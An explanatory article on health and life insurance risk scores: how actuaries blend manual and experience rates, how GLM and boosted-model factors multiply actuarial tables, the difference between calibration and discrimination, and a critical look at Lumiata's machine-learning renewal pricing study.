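# Interpretable risk scores and black-box models in healthcare: which are easier to deploy, and why

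## Health risk scores, actuarial tables and the people who use them

A health risk score estimates a person's or group's chance of a medical event, or the expected cost of their care, over a stated period. Examples are a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years and an expected cost of $590 a month for each employee of a small firm. Most older scores come from a table or a short formula. Many newer ones come from machine-learning models, which are fitted to large collections of past records and may combine thousands of inputs.

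Insurers use risk scores to set premiums. Clinics and health plans use them to choose which patients get a preventive drug or a place in an extra-care programme. Hospitals run them continuously on inpatients' vital signs and test results to warn staff when a patient is getting worse, for example from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Different errors matter in each use. An insurer that sets all its rates 10% too low can lose money across its whole business, even if it has ranked its customers perfectly by risk. A care programme with 200 places mostly needs to rank patients correctly. A ward alarm must not sound too often, because nurses will stop responding to it.

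### Setting a rate from tables

An insurer can price a group without machine learning, and newer scores have to fit into the existing method or replace it. *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans* (Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) describes this method for American employers' health plans. Actuaries, who calculate insurance rates, measure cost per member per month. If 100 members cost $1 million in a year and each was enrolled for ten months, the group has 1,000 member months and costs $1,000 per member per month. If each was enrolled for only five months, the figure is $2,000. The figure stays at $2,000 even if one of those members accounts for $900,000 of the total, although a group with one very sick member poses a different risk from a group of moderately expensive ones. Insurers partly correct for this by capping each very large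 claim, typically at $100,000, and adding an average charge for the excess.

The actuary then makes two estimates of next year's cost. The first, the manual rate, comes from actuarial tables, which are standard schedules of expected cost by age, sex and a few other traits. The actuary multiplies a base cost by relative factors. An area factor of 0.9, for example, means that people in that area cost 10% less than average. If the base is $500, the group's age and sex factor is 1.2 and its area factor is 0.9, the manual rate is $500 × 1.2 × 0.9 = $540. The second, the experience rate, comes from the group's own past claims, adjusted for rising prices. Suppose it is $640.

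To combine the two, the actuary takes a weighted average:

predicted cost = c × experience rate + (1 − c) × manual rate

The weight c, between 0 and 1, is called the "credibility" of the group's own claims. The word misleads people who aren't actuaries. In *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, a guide for the Society of Actuaries, Atkinson (2019) repeats a warning that low credibility means the data have low statistical weight, not that they are inaccurate.

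Actuaries commonly set c by first calculating how many claims a group needs before its own record is sufficient alone. They often require a 90% probability that the observed rate lies within 5% of the true one. If claims arrive independently, a count of n claims has a standard deviation of √n, so the requirement is 1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, which gives n = 1,082. A group with fewer claims gets c = √(n / 1,082). With 270 claims, c is 0.5 and the predicted cost in the example is $590. With 68 claims, c falls to 0.25 and the prediction moves towards the table, to $565.

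The calculation assumes that all claims are the same size. Medical claims vary in size, and Atkinson warns that ignoring the variation overstates c, sometimes by a lot. Other methods derive the weight from how much costs vary within and between groups. Health insurers often measure a group's size in member months. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), a professional standard for American actuaries, allows an actuary to assign full, partial or zero credibility without a rigorous mathematical model. In a filing for 2026, Anthem Health Plans of New Hampshire gave its own 2024 experience zero weight, partly because that experience did not represent the new product it was pricing, and used a manual rate drawn from a related company's claims. The traditional method therefore leaves a lot to judgment, but it has the advantage that somebody chose each number and can defend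 it separately.

### The models behind newer scores

A generalised linear model (GLM) gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and transforms the sum into a prediction. With a logarithmic link, the usual choice for costs, adding to the sum multiplies the predicted cost, so a weight of 0.182 becomes a factor of 1.2. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each input's weight with a curve. Expected cost can then fall with age after infancy and climb steeply in old age, and an actuary can plot the curve to check whether it makes sense.

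Gradient boosting combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions. The computer fits a small tree, fits another to the errors that remain, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The prediction is the sum of all the trees. A person can read any one tree, but the effect of age, for example, on the total may depend on many other inputs at once. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, point out that this depends on how the modeller uses boosting. If each tree may use only one input or one pair of inputs, the sum reduces to a set of curves and surfaces that an actuary can plot exactly.

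### Ranking people correctly and getting their risk right

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For a yes-or-no outcome, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the event got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 people given a risk of 10% should have the event. Insurers check something similar with the actual-to-expected ratio, which divides observed costs by predicted costs.

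A model can rank patients well by risk but still overestimate the risks themselves. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. The NICE Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, so Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, but its predicted risks were too high. At the usual threshold of 20%, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2, so a doctor who chose between them by AUC alone would have overtreated patients.

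The problem persists in current scores. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested the formulas that American, European and British guidelines now recommend on about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. The three had similar AUCs, from 0.71 to 0.75 in women and 0.68 to 0.69 in men, and all tended to overestimate risk, particularly in older people. All three are regression formulas with short or moderate lists of familiar inputs, so people can inspect them, but their predictions were still inaccurate for this population.

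Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking, because raising or lowering every prediction by the same rule leaves the order of patients unchanged. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, an older Framingham formula for high blood pressure ranked people about as well as newly built models but gave risks that were too high. At the higher predicted risks, acting on it would have been worse than treating nobody. A simple recalibration brought it close to the best of the new models.

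### One prediction seen three ways

People use "interpretable" to mean at least three different things. A single prediction, such as a 15% risk for a patient when the average is 10%, is enough to show how they differ.

A readable output is a result that the user can interpret and apply without knowing how the model produced it. For example, a nurse can read "15%, or 1.5 times the average" in the same way whether the number came from a printed table or from a model made of a thousand decision trees.

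Now suppose that the model multiplies the average risk by 1.25 for the patient's age, by 1.5 for blood pressure and by 0.8 for a medicine the patient takes. Then 10% × 1.25 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 15%. This is an interpretable model, one whose whole route from inputs to result a person can inspect and follow. The nurse can also work out other cases. A patient with the same age and blood pressure who does not take the medicine would score 18.75%. (That is a fact about the model. It does not show that stopping the medicine would raise anyone's risk by that amount.)

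If the 15% came from a black box instead, an analyst could use a separate method afterwards to explain it. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) illustrate one such method, SHAP, in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. In their example, age adds 2 percentage points to the average, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1, which accounts for the difference of 5. This post-hoc explanation divides up one patient's prediction, but nobody could use it to calculate what the model would predict for the same patient with a different blood pressure.

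A model can have any of these properties without the others. A logistic regression with three inputs is easy to follow, but few nurses will know what to do if the software displays its raw result for this patient, −1.73 on the log-odds scale. Terms also vary across the literature. Padmanabhan and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model works overall and "explainability" for the reasons behind one prediction. Côté and Côté list several kinds of "transparency", one of which requires that a person could redo the entire calculation in a reasonable time. They argue that for insurance, knowing the exact contribution of each input matters most. A vendor's claim that a score is interpretable therefore means little unless the vendor specifies which of these it means.

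### Complexity and secrecy

People call a model a black box when they cannot follow how it works. The model may be so complex that its own developers can follow it little better than anyone else, or its owner may keep it secret, in which case it could be a five-line formula that the owner understands perfectly well.

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Publishing every tree in a large boosted model would end the secrecy, but the model would be just as complex. Replacing it with a GLM would end the complexity, but an applicant would learn nothing if the insurer kept the weights secret. A model can also be secret from some people and not others. Under its *2023 Unified Rate Review Instructions*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services publicly posts rate filings for American individual and small-group health plans but leaves out trade secrets and confidential commercial information,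 so a regulator may be able to follow a calculation that a customer cannot. Secrecy can also make a complex model harder to analyse. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) notes that most techniques for analysing neural networks need direct access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have when the model is proprietary.

### Who acts on a score

An underwriter decides which groups an insurer will cover and at what rate. They start from the actuary's figure and add information from sources such as health questionnaires. At the insurer that Kshirsagar and colleagues worked with, each underwriter handled an average of 130 quotes for new customers and 70 renewals. An underwriter with that workload needs a number that converts directly into a change in the quote, and a reason to give customers who ask about the change.

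A nurse or doctor has to reconcile the score with what they see in the patient, as Padmanabhan and colleagues say of sepsis warnings. To do this, they need to know which facts the score already includes. If low blood pressure triggered the alarm, a clinician who then notices the low blood pressure has not independently confirmed the alarm.

Patients make personal decisions based on the number itself, so calibration may matter most to them. Van Calster and colleagues mention couples considering fertility treatment, who get false hope if a model overestimates their chance of a live birth. An insurance applicant, by contrast, wants to know the reasons for the price and whether any of the facts behind it are wrong. The federal instructions partly meet this need by requiring insurers to justify, in a narrative written for consumers, price increases of 15% or more.

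Regulators have to judge the rule an insurer applies to everyone. The federal instructions require a base rate per member per month, which insurers then scale so that the factors for age, area and tobacco use each have a reference value of 1.0. New Hampshire's rules for large-employer cover, as reproduced by Justia, require formulae, factors, sample calculations and the parts of the underwriting manual that explain how staff should vary a rate. An insurer can easily meet this requirement with a table of multipliers, but it is less clear what it would submit for a model with thousands of decision trees.

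Insurers seem cautious here. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reports on 93 American health insurers for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators. Of these, 92% were using, planning to use, or exploring AI or machine learning. In product pricing and plan design as a whole, 37% had models in production, but none had put one into production to calculate rating factors. The survey counted GLMs and GAMs, which are interpretable, as AI, so either something besides opacity holds insurers back, or some of them did not think of their ordinary regressions when they answered.

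People usually frame the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Côté and Côté cite studies in which gradient boosting predicted insurance losses better than GLMs did, and an insurer that accepts a less accurate model will charge some customers too much and others too little. The trade-off is less clear when the output is a relative factor, because an opaque model can produce a factor of 1.2 as easily as a table can. The underwriter would then have an easily applied number without losing accuracy, but couldn't see where it came from. We don't yet know which users that would satisfy, or how much accuracy would be lost by giving the others a model they can follow.

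## How a multiplicative adjustment to an actuarial table works

Relative factors multiply because the models behind them add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an actuary fits a GLM to death rates using two medical conditions. Each input, x₁ or x₂, equals 1 for applicants who have the condition and 0 for those who do not. With a logarithmic link, the model is

log(rate) = log(baseline) + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

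Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product:

rate = baseline × exp(b₁x₁) × exp(b₂x₂)

If b₁ is 0.405, people with the first condition die at exp(0.405) = 1.5 times the baseline rate. If b₂ is 0.182, the factor for the second condition is exp(0.182) = 1.2. The factor for a condition that a person doesn't have is exp(0) = 1, which leaves the rate unchanged. For an applicant with both conditions and a baseline of 4 deaths per 1,000 a year, the model gives 4 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 7.2 per 1,000.

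The actuary can let the GLM estimate the baseline or take it from a published table. To use a table, they add the logarithm of its rate to the sum with a weight fixed at 1, which statisticians call an offset. The regression then estimates only how people's rates differ from the table's.

### Hazard ratios from the Cox model

Medical studies of survival often report hazard ratios from the Cox model, which dates from 1972. The hazard is the death rate at a given moment among people who are still alive. The model has the same form as the GLM above, except that the baseline is a curve over time:

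h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

If two people differ only in the first condition, dividing one hazard by the other cancels everything except exp(b₁). This is the hazard ratio, which the model assumes is constant over time.

The same cancellation lets researchers estimate the weights without knowing h₀(t). Each time someone in the study dies, the researchers compare that person with everyone who was then at risk. Given that one person in this group died, the probability that it was a particular person is that person's exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) divided by the group's total. Researchers choose the weights that make the observed deaths most probable. The weights give the ratios between people's death rates but not the rates themselves, so an insurer also needs a base mortality table, as The Actuary's *A Disruptive Perspective* (2018) points out. The obvious next step is to multiply the table by the hazard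 ratio.

### Training a boosted model on top of a table

Gradient boosting can produce a factor in the same way. The sum of the trees, F(x), takes the place of the weighted inputs:

log(predicted deaths) = log(deaths expected from the table) + F(x)

Before the first tree, F(x) is zero, so everyone's factor is 1 and the prediction is the same as the table's. Suppose one branch of the first tree contains people for whom the table predicts 20 deaths, but 30 died. The best single factor for that branch is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. Boosting applies only a small part of each correction, to avoid fitting chance patterns. If it applies a tenth of the correction on the logarithmic scale, the branch gets a factor of 1.04, and later trees fit the remaining difference. After the last tree, each person's prediction is the table's prediction multiplied by exp(F(x)).

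Luteijn, Tam and Fan (2026), in *Bridging transparency and predictive power*, trained boosted models like this on American life insurance records with 273,402 death claims. Their offset was the logarithm of predictions from a GLM or GAM fitted beforehand, but a published table would work the same way. They also limited tree depth so that no more than two inputs could interact. Without such a limit, F(x) can combine dozens of inputs, and the user gets a factor of 1.8 with no breakdown.

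### The underwriter's older method

Life insurers were adjusting tables long before they had regression software. At first they charged riskier applicants as if they were older, according to RGA's *Insurance Future*. The size of the adjustment depended on the opinions of a medical officer and an actuary. *Numerical System of Rating*, an old actuarial paper, says that in some cases tossing a coin might have been just as fair.

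In October 1919, Oscar Rogers and Arthur Hunter of the insurer New York Life presented their numerical rating system as a replacement for earlier methods, according to *Credit Programs* (2016), a newsletter from the reinsurer Hannover Re. An underwriter adds points, called debits, for unfavourable facts and subtracts points, called credits, for favourable ones. The total is the applicant's expected mortality as a percentage of standard mortality. *The Statistical Basis of the Numerical Rating System* describes a version that starts with a rating of 95 or more for the applicant's build, then adds as few as 10 points for a minor problem, such as a long-past case of pleurisy, and 100 or more for a serious one. Rogers and Hunter insisted on mortality data. Kita's *The Rating of Substandard Lives* quotes their argument that someone with no data on a hazard cannot judge it expertly.

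Insurers still use debits, which are added rather than multiplied. An underwriter who gave the applicant above 50 debits for the first condition and 20 for the second would reach 170% of the table, or 6.8 deaths per 1,000, compared with 7.2 from the GLM. The gap of 0.4 is 4 × 0.5 × 0.2, the baseline times the amount by which each factor exceeds 1. The gap grows quickly for serious conditions. Factors of 3 and 2 multiply to 6 times the table, but the equivalent 200 and 100 debits give only 4 times.

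Adding debits and multiplying factors assume different things about how the conditions kill people, so neither method is right in general. In *Mortality Methods*, a course for insurance doctors and underwriters, Ashley, Rigatti and colleagues discuss an applicant with heart disease (100 debits) and a raised risk of melanoma (50 debits). They point out that in a large group of such applicants, some will die of each condition, so both should count, although some underwriters would charge only for the heart disease because an applicant can die only once. If the two causes are independent, each adds its own deaths, so adding debits is nearly exact. It overstates the total very slightly because it counts twice the rare person whom both causes would have killed in the same year. In the example, it gives 6.8 instead of 6.798. Multiplying the factors assumes that the second condition also raises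 the number of deaths from the first, which is plausible for smoking and high blood pressure but much less so for heart disease and melanoma.

A GLM can allow for this with an interaction, an extra factor for people who have both conditions. A factor of 0.944 would bring 7.2 down to 6.8. But someone has to think of including the interaction or find it with another method. When Luteijn and colleagues used boosted trees to search for interactions, the most important one was between age and policy size, which a table with a separate factor for each would have missed.

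### One factor per input, or one factor in total

The GLM and a boosted model may both give an applicant a factor of 1.8. The GLM's factor is the product of 1.5 and 1.2, and an underwriter can look up, question and change each of those numbers separately, whereas the boosted model may have no readable components behind its final factor.

Any model can produce a number of this second kind. If f is a positive prediction from any source, then

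f = table × (f ÷ table)

If a neural network predicts 7.2 deaths per 1,000 and the table lists 4, the software divides the first by the second and displays 1.8. Any model's positive predictions can be written as multiples of the table's rates, however complicated or secret the model is, so presenting a score as a multiplier is no evidence that anyone can follow how the model works.

The total factor also depends on the table. For a 45-year-old man, Ashley and colleagues show a death rate of 3.86 per 1,000 in the general US population, 1.56 in an insurance table for non-smokers who passed their medical checks long ago, and 0.35 for non-smokers who have just passed them. A predicted rate of 3.86 per 1,000 is therefore a factor of 1, 2.5 or 11, depending on which table the vendor divided by. Shavelle, Strauss and Paculdo, in *Computing Exact Excess Death Rates From a Published Mortality Study*,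 warn that the choice of baseline often affects the result more than any other assumption.

Even so, the form is useful. A factor of 1 leaves the table's figure unchanged, and users can tell at once whether an applicant is above or below it. Underwriters already have rules for this scale. Ashley and colleagues describe a policy that the insurer may offer to anyone whose expected mortality is at most 300% of standard, and staff could apply that limit to a score of 3.2 without retraining. (Members of the public have more trouble with relative risks.) The insurer can also cap the factor, for example between 0.5 and 3, so that a strange input cannot produce an absurd price. If it trusts the score only partly, it can shrink the factor towards 1, as it does when it blends a group's own claims with the manual rate. With a weight of 0.5, a factor of 1.8 becomes 1.4. If the data for the score are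 missing, it can use 1 and charge the table rate, although people with missing data may not be average risks.

The user can do all of this without understanding the model, which is probably a large part of why such scores are easy to introduce. But the factor has to mean what the user thinks it means, and there are several reasons it might not.

### Factors that change with age

An underwriter who multiplies every death rate in a table by 2.78 assumes that the applicant's relative risk will stay at 2.78 for life. For many conditions it falls with age, because healthy people's death rates also rise steeply. In *Differential impact of smoking on cardiac or non-cardiac death according to age*, current smokers' hazard ratio for death from any cause was 2.78 at age 50, 2.53 at 60, 1.96 at 70 and 1.55 at 80. After adjustment for other differences between smokers and non-smokers, it fell less, from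 1.70 at 50 to 1.29 at 80. The fall was steeper in *Not All Smokers Die Young*, where smoking roughly tripled the death rate in the youngest age group but raised it by only about 20% at 80.

In an American life table reproduced in *Life Expectancy for Life Care Planners* (Kush, Day and Reynolds, 2013), a 50-year-old man can expect to live 29.1 more years. Multiplying his death rate at every later age by 2.78 reduces this to about 19.7 years. If the factor instead falls to 2.53 at 60, 1.96 at 70 and 1.55 at 80, he can expect about 21.2 years. The table includes smokers, so these figures only illustrate the size of the error. An insurer that used the constant factor would charge him too much for life insurance and set aside too little for a lifetime pension, because it would underestimate how long he would live.

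The evidence on smoking is mixed, though. *Smoking history, eligibility for lung cancer screening and risk of death* followed a cohort in Heidelberg and analysed deaths from lung cancer and from other causes separately. For men who smoked or had recently quit, the hazard ratio for other causes rose from 2.07 below age 50 to 2.56 in their sixties and was still 2.55 from age 70. For lung cancer, it fell from about 54 in their sixties to 13 from age 70, though with wide margins of error. A factor that declines at every age would have been wrong for most of these men's deaths.

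Underwriting manuals may reduce relative risks with age more often than they should. *Age dependent decline of relative risks in life insurance medical underwriting* (2014) describes the practice as common and tests it on data from a large American health survey. Of five measurements, including blood pressure and several blood tests, only systolic blood pressure had a relative risk that changed significantly with age. However, all the participants were under 70 at the start, and the decline in relative risk may matter most after that age.

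The choice can decide whether someone gets cover. Ashley and colleagues work through the case of a 61-year-old woman with heart failure who applied for the policy with the 300% limit. A Swedish study of similar patients implied 1.91 times the population's death rate, well within the limit, but those patients were 74 on average. The course scales the ratio by remaining life expectancy, which is 21.95 years at 61 and 11.92 at 74, and gets 1.91 × 21.95 ÷ 11.92 = 3.52, which is over the limit. This rule of thumb is better than ignoring the 13-year difference, but the example includes no measured death rate for 61-year-olds.

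Relative risk can also change with time since the application. PartnerRe's *Decline Mortality* (2024) studied the kind of applicants life insurers normally turn down. The industry has generally assumed that they die at about 500% of the usual non-smoker rate. PartnerRe found that this assumption may suit long policies, but the extra deaths come disproportionately in the early years, so a single multiplier misstates the risk for shorter policies.

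Even a truly constant factor does not translate into a fixed number of years of life. Modig and colleagues (2020) calculate that doubling all death rates lowers life expectancy by about 7 years at birth and about 5 at age 50, depending on how high mortality was to begin with. Væth, Skriver and Støvring, in *The impact of proportional changes in age-specific mortality on life expectancy*, show that multiplying death rates by c changes life expectancy by roughly −log(c) ÷ β, where β is the slope of the logarithm of the death rate against age. If β is 0.1, meaning death rates rise by about 10% with each year of age, doubling them reduces life expectancy by 0.693 ÷ 0.1 = 6.9 years.

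### Double counting and wrong averages

Suppose a table's rates for smokers are already twice its rates for non-smokers. If a score trained on the general population multiplies the rate by another 2 for smoking, the insurer charges smokers for four times the risk of non-smokers. Training with the table as an offset avoids this, because the model estimates only the effects the table leaves out. But the insurer must then retrain the score if it changes tables, for example to one with a smoking split.

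Double counting can also occur within a score. Someone with coronary artery disease usually has narrowed coronary arteries, so an underwriter who adds debits for both counts much the same risk twice. Hannover Re argues that predictive models avoid this because they estimate all the factors together, each adjusted for the others. But The Actuary uses the same two diagnoses as an example of inputs so closely correlated that a Cox model cannot divide the risk between them and gives spurious results. The model's total may still be about right for people who have both, but the separate factors that users can read are unreliable.

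The risk of error is greatest when the factors come from different studies. *Using a Statistical Framework and AI Techniques to Enhance Basic Actuarial Assumptions*, an article in a Society of Actuaries newsletter, builds a score for quick underwriting from separately published effects, since no single dataset covered the combinations. It gives a 30-year-old male non-smoker a baseline of 53.41 more years. Adding up the effects of his high income, graduate degree, professional job, varied and vegetarian diet and good sleep produces a factor of 1.288, which raises this to 68.80 years, or an age of almost 99. The formula is completely transparent, but it probably overstates his life expectancy, because income, education and occupation tend to go together and a study of any one of them may partly measure the other two. The factors also multiply life expectancy, so 1.05 means a longer expected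 life. An underwriter used to factors on death rates would read it as a higher risk of death.

Factors must also average to 1 over the people whom the table describes. Suppose 20% of a population smokes and smokers die at twice the rate of non-smokers of the same age. The general table already reflects this mixture. Applying a factor of 2 to smokers and 1 to everyone else would predict 20% too many deaths. *An Enhanced Approach for Economic Evaluation of Long-Term Benefits* corrects for this by dividing each group's ratio by the average ratio in the population:

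adjusted factor = ratio ÷ sum of (each group's share × its ratio)

Here the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and dividing by it gives smokers 1.67 and non-smokers 0.83. Medicare, which multiplies its payments to private health plans by a risk score, rescales the scores for the same reason.

Insurers can deliberately choose adjustments that don't average out to the table's mortality. Hannover Re criticises programmes that give credits for good results but no debits for bad ones, because every such factor lowers the predicted mortality. *Implications for the use of credits applied to preferred knock-out criteria* (2013) objects to using credits to move applicants between discount classes defined by pass-or-fail limits. The limits describe the worst applicant a class will accept, so most members are better than that, and the class's rates should already reflect it.

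A simple check is the actual-to-expected ratio. *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (Chancel, Bradier and colleagues, 2022) reports it for seven models of American survey data. For people whose data was not used to fit the models, the ratio ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, which is close enough to 1 given a standard error of about 5%. An insurer should repeat the check by age group, because a factor that is too low at 50 and too high at 80 can still give the right total.

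### What a hazard ratio measures

When a hazard ratio changes during a study, the Cox model still produces a single number, a kind of average over the follow-up period. A treatment that raises deaths in the first month and lowers them afterwards could have a hazard ratio of about 1. The average depends on how long the researchers followed people, so two studies of the same treatment can produce different ratios even if both were done correctly.

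The ratio can also change when each person's relative risk stays the same. Suppose half of a population is frail, with a death rate of 10% a year, and half is robust, with a rate of 1%. Smoking doubles the rate for everyone. At the start, smokers as a group die twice as fast as non-smokers. But frail smokers die soonest, so after ten years the surviving smokers are mostly robust, while many frail non-smokers are still alive. The ratio between the two groups has fallen to about 1.26, although smoking still doubles each person's risk. *The Deviant Dynamics* gives the general theory of such mixed populations, in which individuals' death rates rise faster than those of their cohort. *Not All Smokers Die Young* suggests that hidden differences of this kind may explain its weak ratio at age 80.

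An insurer wants to know how many of its 80-year-old smokers will die, and 1.26 is the right factor for that group. But a doctor would be wrong to use it to tell an 80-year-old that smoking had become fairly harmless.

*Life with hazard ratios*, by dynomight, also describes a more basic confusion between hazards and probabilities. If 50% of a group would die within ten years, doubling the hazard throughout raises the figure to 75%, not 100%, because fewer people remain alive to die in the later years. Users should therefore multiply the annual rates in the table by the hazard ratio and recalculate survival from the results. A hazard ratio also may not apply to new groups. Gitsels, Kulinskaya and Wright (2018) use blood pressure treatment to show the danger of applying clinical trial results to much wider populations.

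### Other ways to adjust the table

When a constant multiplier fits badly, the simplest alternative for actuaries is to add an excess death rate to the table. If a group of 55-year-old men has 30 deaths per 1,000 a year and the table's rate is 7.7, the excess is 22.3. Insurers call the matching charge a flat extra and often use it for dangerous jobs, where the added risk has little to do with age. Ashley and colleagues also recommend it for a small unruptured brain aneurysm, because the risk of rupture is much the same at most ages. According to Shavelle and colleagues, the choice of baseline affects an excess less than it does a ratio.

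A third option is a multiplier that declines. Klein and Denker (2022), in *Substandard Structured Settlement Annuities*, give this formula for a person aged x at the start:

relative risk after t years = R^((α − x − t) ÷ (α − x))

R is the relative risk at the starting age, and α is the age at which the relative risk reaches 1. The logarithm of the relative risk falls linearly with age, as happens when both groups' death rates rise exponentially but the healthier group's rate rises faster. If R is 3 at age 50 and α is 100, the relative risk at 75 is the square root of 3, or about 1.73.

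The methods give very different results over a long policy. The table below applies three of them to the rates that Ashley and colleagues give for male non-smokers insured at 50: a constant factor of 1.5, a flat extra of 5 deaths per 1,000, and a factor that starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 at age 100.

| Age | Table rate per 1,000 | Constant factor | Flat extra | Declining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
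| 50 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 5.52 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 3.16 | 4.74 | 8.16 | 4.37 |
| 70 | 10.95 | 16.43 | 15.95 | 13.97 |
| 75 | 21.14 | 31.71 | 26.14 | 25.89 |

Klein and Denker compared methods on annuities that pay injured people an income for life. An underwriter had given each person a "rated age" to reflect their injury. A 30-year-old woman rated at 50, for example, should have the life expectancy of a healthy 50-year-old. Many sets of yearly death rates are consistent with that life expectancy. Treating her as 50 from the start underestimates deaths in the early years and overestimates them later. A constant excess death rate does the reverse, and the declining multiplier falls in between.

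On records with about 7,000 deaths, all three methods predicted too many deaths overall because the underwriters had overestimated how deadly the injuries were, especially when they added more than 20 years to someone's age. Klein and Denker then adjusted each method to the early years of data and tested it on later years. The declining multiplier did best, with an actual-to-expected ratio between 90% and 110% for every block of policies. Klein and Denker also prefer it because each of its parameters has a clear purpose that an actuary can explain to managers. The result comes from one unusual kind of customer, and they advise refitting the method for every block.

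A risk score that returns one factor on the day of application doesn't specify how that factor changes as the person ages. For the 50-year-old with a factor of 3, the predicted mortality at age 75 is 63 deaths per 1,000 if the factor stays constant and 37 if it declines to 1 at age 100. Anyone who applies the score to a long policy has to choose how the factor changes and check that choice against later deaths, whether or not the model is interpretable.

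## Two machine-learning scores built for insurance underwriters

Kshirsagar and colleagues, who worked at the healthcare analytics company Lumiata, write that people can multiply an existing actuarial rate by their algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works. Their evidence comes from a study with a large, unnamed American health insurer. The life insurer MassMutual also built a score from a model that is hard to follow. It put the score into routine use but doesn't present it as a multiplier.

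### The Lumiata study

Employers with fewer than 500 enrolled people make up a third of medical insurance customers but bring in half of the earnings, according to the study. They also leave sooner than larger employers, after five years on average, and an insurer has to keep a group for several years before making money on it. Insurers will therefore accept a lower price at renewal to keep a good customer. To do this safely, they need to know which groups' costs their pricing model has overestimated. Lumiata tried to find groups that would cost less than 95% of what the insurer's model predicted.

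The researchers used claims data for 14 million members from 2015 to 2017. They began with more than 5 million possible inputs per person, including age, sex, past costs, and counts of diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory results over several periods. After they dropped the rare inputs, a gradient boosting model used about 4,000 to predict each member's monthly cost. The software then averaged the predictions for everyone in an employer's group.

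A second boosting model adjusted this average, because groups gain and lose members before and during the year the quote covers. It had only seven inputs, including the members' mean age, the group's recent growth and its share of high-cost members. The adjustment reduced the average error by about 10%.

Underwriters prepare quotes months before a contract renews, so the researchers could not use claims from the four months before renewal. For a group that renewed on 1 January, the model could use claims up to the end of August and had to predict costs for the next calendar year. The insurer held back the outcomes of 648 groups, with 349,715 members, and gave Lumiata one chance to beat the insurer's own model on them.

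| Measure | Insurer's model | Lumiata's model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of average cost (lower is better) | 0.239 | 0.192 |
| R² (higher is better) | 0.265 | 0.334 |
| Gini index (higher is better) | 0.600 | 0.588 |

The insurer's predictions for groups were off by about 24% of the average cost, and Lumiata's by about 19%. Lumiata's R², the share of the variation in groups' costs that the predictions account for, was about a quarter higher. But its Gini index, which measures how well a model ranks groups by cost, was slightly worse.

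### Was the comparison fair?

The insurer's model predicted paid costs, the part of each bill that the insurer covers. Lumiata only had allowed costs, which also include the member's share, so its model predicted those instead. Suppose a member has to pay the first $1,000 of their care each year. If their care costs $2,000 one year and $2,200 the next, the allowed cost rises by 10%, but the insurer's payment rises by 20%, from $1,000 to $1,200. An error in predicting how much care people need is therefore a larger share of the paid cost than of the allowed cost. This makes paid costs harder to predict, which may explain some of Lumiata's 20% improvement.

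Lumiata also fitted its group model to minimise the average absolute error, the first measure in the table, which the researchers note amounts to estimating the median cost. If nine similar groups cost $400 per member per month and a tenth costs $1,400, the median is $400 but the mean is $500, and an insurer that charged all ten $400 would lose money. A model that estimates the median will do well on average absolute error, whereas the standard actuarial formula estimates the mean. This can't fully explain Lumiata's lead, because R² favours predictions close to the mean and Lumiata was ahead on that too.

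The timing of the test matters more, because Lumiata trained its model on costs from 2017, but the test groups renewed between May 2016 and April 2017. The model had therefore learned from costs at other employers that had not yet occurred when the insurer would have prepared its quotes. Kshirsagar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model on new groups but not on a later period, though they expect its advantage over the insurer's model to last. However, the insurer's actuaries presumably had to guess how prices and treatments would change in 2017, while Lumiata's model was trained on data from that year.

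### The traffic-light rule

Lumiata turned its predictions into advice by comparing its predicted cost trend with the insurer's. A trend is the coming year's cost divided by the past year's, so 1.10 means a rise of 10%. If Lumiata's trend is lower, the light is green and the underwriter should take at least 5% off the renewal quote. If it is the same or higher, the light is yellow or red and the underwriter does nothing.

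Suppose the insurer predicts a trend of 1.10 and Lumiata predicts 1.04. The ratio is 0.945 and the light is green. If Lumiata instead predicts 1.09, the ratio is 0.99 and the light is still green, so the underwriter would cut the price by 5% even though the model predicts a saving of only 1%. The researchers set the limit at 1 instead of 0.95 so that they would miss fewer groups that could have had a reduction. But an underwriter who sees only the colour cannot tell a ratio of 0.99 from one of 0.7. Under Lumiata's plan for routine use, the multiplier would have had only two values, 0.95 and 1.

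On the test groups, the rule had a precision of 65% and a recall of 84%. This precision means that of every 100 groups given a green light, 65 would have cost less than 95% of the insurer's prediction and 35 would not. Recall is the share of suitable groups that the rule found, so for every 65 it found, it missed about 12.

If the insurer would otherwise charge each of the 100 groups $1 million and cuts every price by 5%, it gives up $5 million, including $1.75 million on the 35 groups that were not cheap enough to justify the cut. Some of these groups might have left without the discount, so the money may not all be wasted, but the study did not measure whether lower quotes keep customers. For cuts of 10%, precision falls to 56%.

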